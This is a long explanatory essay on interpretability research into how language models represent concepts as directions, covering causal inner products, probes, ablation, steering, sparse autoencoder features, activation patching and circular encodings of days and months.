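Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the output end of the model, where it chooses the next word. They ask whether three things that researchers had called "linear representation" are connected: parallel differences between words, probes that can read an attribute from an activation, and vectors that change the output when added to an activation.

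"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. It specifies each concept by counterfactual pairs, such as (*man*, *woman*) and (*king*, *queen*) for male⇒female, where the arrow shows the positive direction. Two concepts are "causally separable" if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist: *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable because a word cannot be changed into both French and Russian at once.

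A language model of the usual kind turns the text so far into a context vector, which is its activation at the last layer. It also has an output vector for every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to e raised to the dot product of the two. For *queen* and *king* this gives

ln [p(queen) / p(king)] = context · (queen − king)

The left side is called the log-odds. If the dot product is ln 3, or about 1.10, *queen* is three times as likely as *king*. Lowering the dot product by ln 9, or about 2.20, brings it to −ln 3, which makes *king* three times as likely as *queen*.

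Park and colleagues say that a concept has a linear representation among the output words if the vector differences for all its word pairs point in the same direction. If gender meets this condition, one direction gives the log-odds for every gendered pair, up to a scale that depends on the pair, so the direction these differences share also works as a probe on contexts.

They argue that a direction taken from counterfactual pairs is better than an ordinary probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness, but a direction taken from the pairs would not reflect that correlation. The direction is only as good as the pairs, however. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, points out that *king* and *queen* also differ as playing cards.

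### Why ordinary cosines are arbitrary

Changing the output requires another vector, one that represents gender in contexts. Park and colleagues define it through pairs such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Moving from the first context's vector to the second's should raise the odds of female words without changing the odds for any concept separable from gender. The difference between the two vectors need not have the same direction as queen − king.

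An invented example shows why. Let queen − king be (1, 0), let reine − queen be (1, 1), and let the context vector be (1.10, −2.20). *Queen* is then three times as likely as either *king* or *reine*. Suppose we want to reverse the odds of *queen* and *king* without changing the odds between English and French.

| Added to the context vector | Queen to king | Reine to queen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
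| −2.20 × (1, 0) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 27 |
| −2.20 × (1, −1) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

Subtracting the output direction reverses the gender odds but also makes French much less likely. The vector that works, (1, −1), is at right angles to the language direction.

A second model gives all the same odds with queen − king still at (1, 0), but with reine − queen at (0, 1) and the context vector at (1.10, −1.10). The cosine between the gender and language directions is 0.71 in the first model and 0 in the second. The stretched model in the first section had the same problem. In general, after any invertible linear change to the output vectors, a matching change to the context vectors can keep the probabilities the same. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions.

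Park and colleagues therefore propose choosing the geometry so that causally separable concepts are at right angles. They call this way of measuring angles a "causal inner product". In the example, using one amounts to redescribing the first model as the second. They proved that under such a measure the direction for output words and the vector for changing contexts become the same, so the three meanings of "linear representation" describe one thing. The direction and the vector are already the same in the second model, where adding −2.20 × (1, 0) reverses the gender odds without changing the language.

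To find a causal inner product, the researchers assume that learning that a word picked at random from the vocabulary is French tells you almost nothing about whether it is male or female. It then makes sense to rescale the space so that the output vectors spread out equally in every direction, which is called whitening. Many causal inner products are still possible, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring the one they use.

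### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital letters, translations between languages, and male⇒female. For each pair of words, they measured how far the difference between the two vectors reaches along the average difference of the other pairs for the same concept, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random pairs. The real pairs were clearly better aligned for every concept except thing⇒part, as in *bus* and *seats*.

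The evidence for gender comes from 11 pairs. The method only works with words that the model treats as single units, which excludes *princess* because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". Random pairs are also an easier baseline to beat than the shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used for word2vec, although this matters less for a shared attribute such as gender than for capital cities.

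The direction for French⇒Spanish separated random passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, which the gender direction could not do. For the steering test, the researchers used sentence openings that LLaMA-2 would continue with *king*. After "Long live the", its top choices were *king*, *King*, *Queen* and *queen*. As the researchers added more of the gender vector, *king* dropped to third place, then fifth, then out of the top five, which ended up as *queen*, *Queen*, *lady*, *woman* and *women*. Across the openings, the vector raised the odds of *queen* against *king* but did not change the odds of *King* against *king*.

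This result is cleaner than any from word arithmetic, but part of it is guaranteed. At the last layer, the model computes its probabilities directly from these dot products, so any vector with suitable dot products must have this effect. The empirical finding is that a single vector, estimated from 11 pairs, has suitable dot products for both gender and capital letters. Park and colleagues did not study the earlier layers, where nothing guarantees that the rest of the network responds to such a vector.

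### What gradient descent adds

None of this explains why the differences should be parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified world in which every text comes from a set of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

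They first proved a result much like the one for word counts. If the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, then the differences for all gendered pairs are parallel, except in the part of the space that these contexts do not reach. The odds are the same when the concepts are independent, but in real text they rarely are. In their simulations, parallel differences appeared even when the concepts depended on one another in random ways, so something else had to be contributing.

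Their answer is gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in small steps that reduce its error. When the context makes clear that the person is a woman, *king* should have almost no chance against *queen*, and *man* almost none against *woman*. The odds of *king* against *queen* approach zero only if the dot product of the context vector with queen − king keeps growing. So each training step adds a little of the female context vector to queen − king and subtracts a little of the male one. Training also adds and subtracts these two vectors in woman − man. The two differences may start out pointing in any direction, but both keep growing from the same two vectors, and Jiang and colleagues proved that the cosine between them approaches 1 in the limit.

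This version of the theorem holds the context vectors fixed and covers only part of what a language model has to learn. When both sets of vectors are trained together, gradient descent also tends to align the direction for contexts with the direction for output words. Cosines could be arbitrary, because many geometries give the same probabilities, but another of their results is that gradient descent can favour geometries in which independent concepts are nearly at right angles in the ordinary sense. That would explain why researchers who use plain cosines often get sensible results.

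Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, allow the concepts to depend on each other in any way. They proved that a context vector is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text, so it would include a term for the probability that the person is female. They call their conditions mild, but the theorem assumes that the text determines nearly all the relevant concepts. That seems like a strong condition, because sentences often leave something open, as the one about the ruler does.

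### Categories and hierarchies

Gender in these theories has two values and can vary freely, but most categories are nested. Dolphins are mammals, for example, and mammals are animals. Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch extended the causal inner product to nested categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They derived that the step from *animal* to *mammal* should be at right angles to the vector for *animal*, and that a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish should form the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. They reported both patterns in Google's language model Gemma-2B for many categories from WordNet, a dictionary database.

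*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis, with the same code, on cases where the patterns ought to be absent. Joy and sadness are opposites, so words for joy should lie on the negative side of a sadness direction, but they were scattered around zero, as if the two emotions were unrelated. Right angles and neat corners also appeared for nonsense categories, including one that contained *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*, and for real categories when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors.

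The critique attributes these results to whitening and the number of dimensions. Whitening pushes the output vectors towards being at right angles to one another. With at least as many dimensions as words, it would make them exactly perpendicular, and any made-up hierarchy would then satisfy the equations. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, but in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 1/64. The corners are also unsurprising, because a random point in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others. A reader's comment under the critique adds that the original picture for *animal* and *mammal* may be true by construction, since the mammal words helped to define both axes.

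This is a strong objection to treating right angles as evidence that a model has organised its concepts. It also weakens the earlier finding that most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. It does not affect the finding that gendered pairs point the same way, because vectors that are nearly perpendicular by default would not be expected to share a direction by chance. This is also why the random pairs scored lower.

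*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), offers evidence that does not rely on right angles, though it was not written to answer the critique. The researchers estimated linear maps from a thing to the category above it, such as from *Osaka* to *Japan*, in the middle layers of four models from the Llama and Qwen families. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. If the geometry were random, it would not reveal facts such as which country Cairo is in. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right category for 68% of places, 89% of people and 93% of organisations, compared with 55%, 63% and 72% for a standard linear classifier.

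Sakata and colleagues also subtracted the vector for one category and added the vector for another. This changed the model's preference in the intended way for 67% of places but only 35% of research topics. It made the model treat Silvassa, an Indian city, as Japanese, but did not make it treat LeBron James as a tennis player. They had limited the data to facts the models already got right, so these figures are not general success rates.

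The levels of the recovered hierarchies do not always fit together. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia, and classified dolphins as both cetaceans and fish. A person who understood how the categories nest would not accept both answers. The information for each kind of hierarchy took up about 150 to 250 dimensions, so "linear" here does not mean that each hierarchy has a single direction.

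### Does a statistical origin count against its being a concept?

Someone could doubt that man − woman is a concept because the ratio proof uses no facts about men, women or gender. It would work for any two pairs of words whose neighbours happen to differ in the same way. Capitalisation and word frequency, which are among the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested, have the same formal standing as gender. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the same work, the speaker says that concepts "don't need to have an ontological status for the model" and describes them as things that people can articulate and vary, so by that definition what counts as a concept depends on the people who choose the pairs.

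The reply is that how something came about rarely determines what it is. Children also learn many of their categories from regularities in what they see and hear, and nobody concludes from this that they have no concepts. The regularities in text are not arbitrary either. *He* is common near *man* and *king* largely because writers use it for men. Removing every direct pairing of *king* with *queen* also doesn't eliminate the difference, so the model cannot simply have memorised which words go together.

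The doubter is right that if parallel differences follow from word counts, finding them is no evidence that the model has grasped anything beyond what would produce those counts. But this doesn't show that nothing learned from statistics can be a concept. On the other side, Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues assume that concepts generate the text, and then show that training would recover them. Because their theorems start from that assumption, they aren't evidence that real text arises in that way.

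The statistical account better explains what the direction contains. According to the ratio proof, man − woman reflects the ratio for every context word, including words that aren't about gender. Likewise, an attribute in Korchinski and colleagues' model is anything that changes a word's neighbours in a regular way. This helps explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues found *waitress* and *sewing* on the same side of the same line.

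## How can one tell whether the model uses a direction?

The statistics of text can produce a gender direction even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. To test for use, researchers need a task in which gender matters. Suppose a language model has read "My sister is a doctor. After work" and has to predict the next word. *She* is a better guess than *he*. Researchers can then test whether the model's preference for *she* depends on where its activation lies along the gender direction.

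The tests are easier to follow in an invented model whose activation after the word *work* has only two numbers. The first tracks how medical the text is, and the second tracks gender, with positive values for men. The later layers set the log-odds of *he* against *she* equal to the gender number. For the text about the sister, the activation is (2, −1.10), so *she* is three times as likely as *he*. For "My brother is a plumber. After work", it is (0, 1.10), so *he* is three times as likely as *she*.

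| Change to the sister's activation | New activation | Odds of *she* to *he* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1.10) | 3 to 1 |
| Ablation: remove the gender direction | (2, 0) | 1 to 1 |
| Steering: add 2.20 along the gender direction | (2, 1.10) | 1 to 3 |
| Swapping: copy only the brother's gender number | (2, 1.10) | 1 to 3 |
| Swapping: copy the brother's whole activation | (0, 1.10) | 1 to 3 |

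### Probes and control tasks

A probe changes nothing in the model. Researchers run many sentences about men and women through the network, record the activations, and label each one with the person's gender. They train the probe to predict the labels from some of these activations, then measure its error on the rest. As Harding explains, a low error guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information about gender. But the experiment doesn't involve the later layers, so the probe would do just as well if those layers ignored gender.

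The probe may also succeed because of what it learned in its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* asks whether a probe's success shows that the network represents the concept or only that the probe has learned the task. Activations usually preserve which words a sentence contains, so a flexible probe could memorise that *sister* and *aunt* go with one label and *brother* and *uncle* with the other.

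A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. Researchers randomly assign each word to one of two groups, perhaps putting *sister* and *uncle* in one and *brother* and *aunt* in the other, and train the same kind of probe to predict the groups. Nothing in the language corresponds to these groups, so the probe can only succeed by memorising words. If it does much better on gender than on the random groups, the activations probably arrange gender so that it is easy to read. This is stronger evidence about what the activations contain, but it is not evidence that the model uses that information.

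### Subtracting averages

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation for texts about men from the average for texts about women. Researchers then check whether positions along this direction separate new texts about women from new texts about men. They can also check whether a second set of texts gives the same direction.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness, in *From Stories to Features* (2026). They had language models write about two million short stories in five languages and ten genres, at a total cost of about $500. The two stories in each comparison shared a setting and differed, as far as possible, only in the chosen attribute.

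Directions computed from eight stories on each side sorted new stories well. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen story from one side scored higher than one from the other side 81% to 93% of the time. But two directions computed from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and with 500 it was above 0.99. Many different directions can separate the same two groups, so good classification does not show that researchers have found *the* direction for an attribute.

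The directions also worked outside the invented stories. Scherbakov and colleagues searched samples of real conversations and web pages for the passages that matched each direction best, and had another language model judge the matches. Every direction had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and about nine in ten had at least 64. The test covered only the best matches, so it gives little evidence of how many cases the directions miss.

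A stable direction can still be the wrong one. In the invented model, subtracting the sister's activation from the brother's gives (−2, 2.20), which mixes gender with medicine. If the women in the texts are mostly doctors and the men mostly plumbers, more texts won't separate the two, just as more word pairs don't in word2vec. As Scherbakov and colleagues point out, one concept can also give different directions depending on what it is contrasted with, so they treat each pair, rather than each concept, as having a direction.

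### Removing a direction

Researchers can test whether the model uses the direction by ablating it. They subtract each activation's projection onto the direction, or replace that projection with its average, and then run the later layers on the result. If the model then predicts pronouns less accurately, the later layers depended on something that the ablation removed.

The model may be using something other than gender. Removing the mixed direction (−2, 2.20) from the sister's activation gives about (0.55, 0.50). This makes the text much less medical and *he* about 1.6 times as likely as *she*, although removing gender should have made them equally likely.

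In Harding's example, a model reads "The man with the children [blank] at us" and correctly prefers *waves* to *wave*. Researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, the preference disappears, and they conclude that the model was using that information. But the preference could also have disappeared because the ablation scrambled the model's analysis of which words belong together. Harding therefore requires that an ablation leave other properties intact, which researchers can check with probes for those properties. They can't check every property, so they have to choose the most likely confounders.

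One can also compare removing the gender direction with removing a random direction, but this is a weak test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, removing a single random direction changes very little, so removing almost any direction along which activations vary a lot will do more damage. A fairer comparison is to remove a direction along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the gender direction.

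Even if the ablation has no effect, the model may still use gender. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words after the gender direction was removed, and later layers might be able to do the same. Harding's definition allows for this by counting an ablation only if it reduces what can be read by every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for what the later layers can compute. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier drew curved boundaries, so its success would not matter if those layers could draw only straight ones. Later layers can also compensate for damage, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls "self-repair".

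### Adding a direction

In steering, researchers give the model a neutral prompt and add a multiple of the vector to its activations while it generates text. They then measure whether the text shows more of the attribute and still makes sense. If it does, later layers respond to the vector in roughly the expected way.

Scherbakov and colleagues steered with nearly all their vectors, using prompts that favoured neither side. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for a short post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. Without steering, it wrote that hard work and opportunity make change possible. When steered towards helplessness, it wrote that people are often stuck. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the intended attribute, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, averaged between 1.18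 and 1.27 at each model's best settings, so steering had a real effect but fell well short of reliable control.

Steering can mislead in much the same way as ablation. Adding (−2, 2.20) to the sister's activation makes *he* more likely, but it also shifts the represented occupation from doctor toward plumber. A large enough vector can disrupt the computation and change the odds of many words. Researchers therefore need to compare the vector's effect with that of random vectors of the same length. If those make *he* more likely about as often, the result is not evidence that the model uses the direction for gender.

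Failed steering is also hard to interpret. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) ended every prompt with the same four formatting markers and varied the marker at which they recorded the activations. For about 100 fears, such as a fear of marriage, vectors from one marker steered Llama 3.1 8B successfully 74.5% of the time, while vectors from the next marker succeeded 9.3% of the time. No marker was best for every kind of concept, and the one that worked well for fears was worse for moods than the last two. With a method that chooses the position automatically, among other changes, they steered about 95% of 512 concepts, compared with less than half for earlier methods. Someone who had tried only the earlier methods could easily have concluded that the model had no usable direction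 for hundreds of these concepts.

Successful steering doesn't show where the model normally gets its information. The later layers might respond to an added gender vector but, without one, select *she* or *he* based on the earlier word *sister*. To show that the model normally relies on the direction, researchers also need a good ablation.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

So far researchers have chosen an attribute and then looked for its direction. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a small extra network that learns a long list of directions from a model's activations, without labels, and rewrites each activation as

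activation ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises large strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given input. Researchers then look at the texts in which a direction is strongest and name it after what those texts have in common.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released that year. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, or "features", but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million word pieces. On average, fewer than 300 were active at once. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features left up to 35% unexplained.

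One of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested its specificity, meaning whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). When the feature was strongly active, the examples nearly always concerned the bridge. When it was less active, they included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

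A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is sensitive if it is active whenever the bridge comes up. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes sensitivity as harder to measure and gives only a basic check. The researchers fed in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and in every example this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

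*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", arguing that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. This is compatible with the specificity test, since weak activations can greatly outnumber strong ones, but it means the name describes only the feature's strongest activations. The researchers reply that the strongest activations affect the model's behavior most.

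To test whether a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge influences Claude's answers, researchers fixed it at ten times its highest natural strength. Claude ordinarily said it had no physical form when asked about it. With the feature fixed, it claimed to be the bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits". General damage to the model would not explain such a fluent and specific answer. But the feature never reaches that strength in ordinary use. To find out whether the model uses the feature when somebody mentions "the orange bridge in SF", researchers would have to switch it off while the model processes such a text and see whether the model can still name the bridge.

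Good reconstruction and classification are also not enough to show that an autoencoder's directions are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed frozen at random values. When the researchers used the five most useful features to classify inputs, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower. A version that could make only small adjustments to its random directions reconstructed activations about as well as the ordinary ones, and sometimes better. These results don't make the Golden Gate feature an illusion, because random directions would not be expected to single out one bridge in half a dozen languages.

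### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation swapping, usually called "activation patching", doesn't require choosing a strength. Researchers run the model on two texts and copy an activation, or part of one, from the first run into the second. If copying from the sentence about the brother makes the model write *he* about the sister, the copied part carries something that can determine the pronoun. But a whole activation also carries unrelated information, so researchers try to copy as little as possible.

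Copying part of one activation into another can create combinations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple case that enough of these swaps must produce some activations outside the natural range. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, including (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Copying the first number of the first point into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre. The later layers' response to such an activation may be poor evidence of how they process ordinary text.

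A swap can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Imagine another model in which the first number varies with gender but the later layers don't use it. A nonzero second number would change the pronoun, but that number is normally always zero. The sister is at (−1, 0) and the brother at (1, 0). If researchers replace only the sister's position along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the brother's, her activation becomes (0, 1), and the nonzero second number changes the pronoun. The model's ordinary choice of pronoun does not depend on the diagonal direction, though the experiment seems to show that it does. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a demonstration of this problem by Makelov and colleagues, and a reply that disputes how common it is. It also cites a more general result that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they search for the matching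 parts with flexible enough transformations.

Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping altered activations close to natural ones. In ordinary steering, they move an activation in a straight line from one group's average towards another's. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves it along a possibly curved surface fitted to natural activations. Staying on that surface rules out unnatural activations as the explanation for a surprising result, but a correlated attribute can also vary along the surface.

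### Word arithmetic inside GPT-2

The tests described so far add or remove vectors that researchers computed. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looks for additions that a model performs by itself. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running activation. The researchers applied the model's final word-choosing step to that activation at earlier layers to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

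Researchers asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland. After layer 18, the model's top prediction was *Poland*. In layer 19, a component called a feedforward network added a vector, and the top prediction became *Warsaw*. The researchers saved that vector and ran the model on nonsense text that didn't mention capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. The model would have continued with *China*, but when they replaced the output of the feedforward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the top prediction became *Beijing*.

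Across 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the correct capital from about 10th place to 3rd on average, but made it the top word in only 21.3% of cases. Similar vectors ranked the right word first 53.5% of the time for capitalising words and 7.8% of the time for past tenses. For capital cities, the most common failure was that the vector had no real effect. Sometimes a wrong city ranked first, such as Vienna for Armenia.

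These results show that the model can move from a country towards its capital by adding a vector, but they may not show that it has one vector meaning "capital of". A vector that only favoured capital cities in general might have a similar effect, since an activation that stands for China probably already favours Beijing over Vienna. Fournier and colleagues found the same ambiguity in word2vec. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for relations in which each item has a single partner. Its effect on capitals and past tenses was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model.

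The evidence that GPT-2 uses such additions is nevertheless better than the evidence for most directions, because the model produced the vector itself while answering a question. Ablation also supports this claim. The model needed its later feedforward networks to recall an answer from training, but removing them made comparatively little difference when the answer was already in the prompt.

### When two directions overlap

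An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid. People often judge such arguments by whether the conclusion is plausible, and so do language models. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* whether models do this because their directions for validity and plausibility overlap.

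They wrote 1,280 short arguments and tested ten models. Qwen2.5-32B answered as follows when it had to judge validity without reasoning step by step.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% correct | 61% correct |
| Invalid argument | 68% correct | 98% correct |

The model's accuracy on valid arguments was 39 percentage points lower when the conclusion was false, and its accuracy on invalid arguments was about 31 points lower when the conclusion was true. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of these two drops, 0.348 (about 35 points), the "content effect".

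The validity direction is the average activation when the model answered "valid" minus the average when it answered "invalid". The plausibility direction was computed in the same way, from questions about whether a statement was true. Adding or subtracting either vector in the later layers reversed nearly all of the model's answers on the task that vector came from. In the two main models, the cosine between the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity direction's cosines with two unrelated directions, for harmlessness and for whether one category includes another, were between −0.17 and 0.13.

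The plausibility vector also reversed judgements of validity, and the validity vector reversed judgements of truth. Across the models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the two vectors overlapped more. This correlation is better evidence than a cosine alone, because it links the geometry to errors that the models make without any intervention.

It is less clear what the overlap consists of. Part of the shared direction could stand for approval, because the researchers took the vectors just before the model gave its answer, and both "valid" and "true" are favourable verdicts. The two comparison directions make it unlikely that any pair of two-way choices would overlap this much, but they don't entirely rule out approval as an explanation. Overlap is also not enough to produce the errors. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step, its content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096, but across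 the models the overlap did not differ significantly with such reasoning.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to correct the bias. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made nearly as many mistakes, but they no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was true. For Qwen3-14B the paper reports a rise from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it gives the same 96.7% for that model with step-by-step reasoning, so the number may be a mistake. The correcting vector contains whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts, so it may also work by making the prompt look more like a logic question.

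### Harding's criteria and the choice of a pronoun

Harding's three criteria are information, use and possible misrepresentation. For a gender direction that affects pronouns, they translate into experiments fairly directly.

The information criterion requires a probe that can determine from the activations whether the person in a sentence is male or female. A control task and sentences with unfamiliar words would help show that the probe is not relying on memorization.

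To show that the model uses gender information, researchers need an ablation that prevents every plausible probe from reading gender but leaves the person's profession, the grammar and other relevant properties readable. If the model uses this information, it should then choose pronouns less accurately. If ablating only *man − woman* leaves gender readable elsewhere, the experiment hasn't met Harding's conditions, regardless of how the model's pronoun choices change. Researchers can then use steering and swapping to test whether a change towards *male* raises the odds of *he* specifically.

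A model misrepresents something when it gets it wrong, not when it merely lacks information about it. Suppose that the invented model is given "My brother is a nurse. After work" and its activation is (2, −0.69), which makes *she* twice as likely as *he*. If researchers change only the gender number, to 1.10, *he* becomes three times as likely as *she*. On Harding's account, this improvement is evidence that the model had misrepresented the brother as female. An activation of (2, 0) would instead indicate a lack of information about his gender, since it would make the two pronouns equally likely. Calling the change to 1.10 a correction assumes that the direction is supposed to track gender rather than the pronoun that usually accompanies *nurse*. Whether it is supposed to do so is a question for a theory of content.

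*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a network that classifies things as the same or different. When part of the network treats two different inputs as the same and the output is wrong, it is natural to say that this part misrepresented the inputs and that this helps explain the error.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion. It argues that whether a representation is correct does not by itself explain behavior, so a test for representation need not require the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A direction might pass every test for choosing pronouns but play no part when the model translates "my friend" into French, where it has to choose between *mon ami* and *mon amie*. On Harding's criteria, the direction would represent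 gender for the first task but not the second. This makes the claim less general, but researchers can use it to choose their next experiment.

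## Are some concepts not directions at all?

The claim that models encode some concepts as directions is fairly weak, and the gendered pairs in LLaMA-2 and the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude are good evidence for it. A much stronger claim is that models encode every concept this way, so that a complete list of directions would describe everything a model represents. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) credits this distinction to Lewis Smith, who argued the same year that the stronger claim could be wrong.

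Finding more concepts that are directions can't show that all concepts are, because a method that looks for directions will only find directions. Even the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet left part of the activations unexplained, and that part might not consist of more directions.

A system can also follow a rule that none of its internal states represents. The invented program in the first section labels a word royal if its first number is greater than 2. That rule is in the program's instructions, and no direction in the word vectors represents it, so a complete list of directions would leave out part of what the program can be said to know.

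### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model has to work out which day comes three days after Saturday. If it places the days along a line, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, Saturday is at 5, and adding three gives 8, where there is no day. The line also puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, although Monday comes right after Sunday.

On a circle, each day is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, further round than the day before.

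| Day | Position on the line | Angle on the circle | Point on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | (0.623, 0.782) |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | (−0.223, −0.975) |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | (0.623, −0.782) |

Three days are 154.3 degrees. Adding this to Saturday's angle gives 411.4 degrees, which is the same point on the circle as 51.4 degrees, or Tuesday, so the calculation needs no separate rule for the end of the week.

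A single difference vector cannot represent the step from one day to the next. Tuesday − Monday is (−0.377, 0.782) and Sunday − Saturday is (0.846, 0.193). Both are steps to the next day, but their cosine is −0.22. All seven steps lead once round the circle and add up to zero, so averaging the differences, which works for gender, would give no "next day" direction.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles like this in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped an autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In the activations rebuilt from one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Another group gave the same result for the months.

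They count a two-dimensional pattern as a single feature only if no rotation splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, but the coordinates of a point on the circle do not, because a first coordinate of 0.623 leaves only two possible values for the second. Real activations meet this definition only to some degree, but the day and month groups in GPT-2 ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 by how well they met it.

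To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, while Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would produce.

In the two better models, the researchers moved the activation for the day or month to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day or month. The circle therefore carries the information that later layers use to identify the day or month, but the experiment doesn't show how they count forward from it.

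### Adding first and consulting the calendar afterwards

A line would also work if the model subtracted 7 whenever a sum ran past the end of the week: 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 − 7 = 1, which is Tuesday. Llama-3.1-8B seems to do something like this with months. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8, then converting 14 to February.

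They traced the addition to layer 18, at the last word piece of the question. The month's circle appears earlier in the question, at the word *August*, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. To test whether layer 18 holds an ordinary sum, the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months. The model answered *February* about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying from a month question into an addition problem produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases (counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never produced a month.

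The copied activations also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both lead to March. A model that only moved around a twelve-month circle would have lost that difference.

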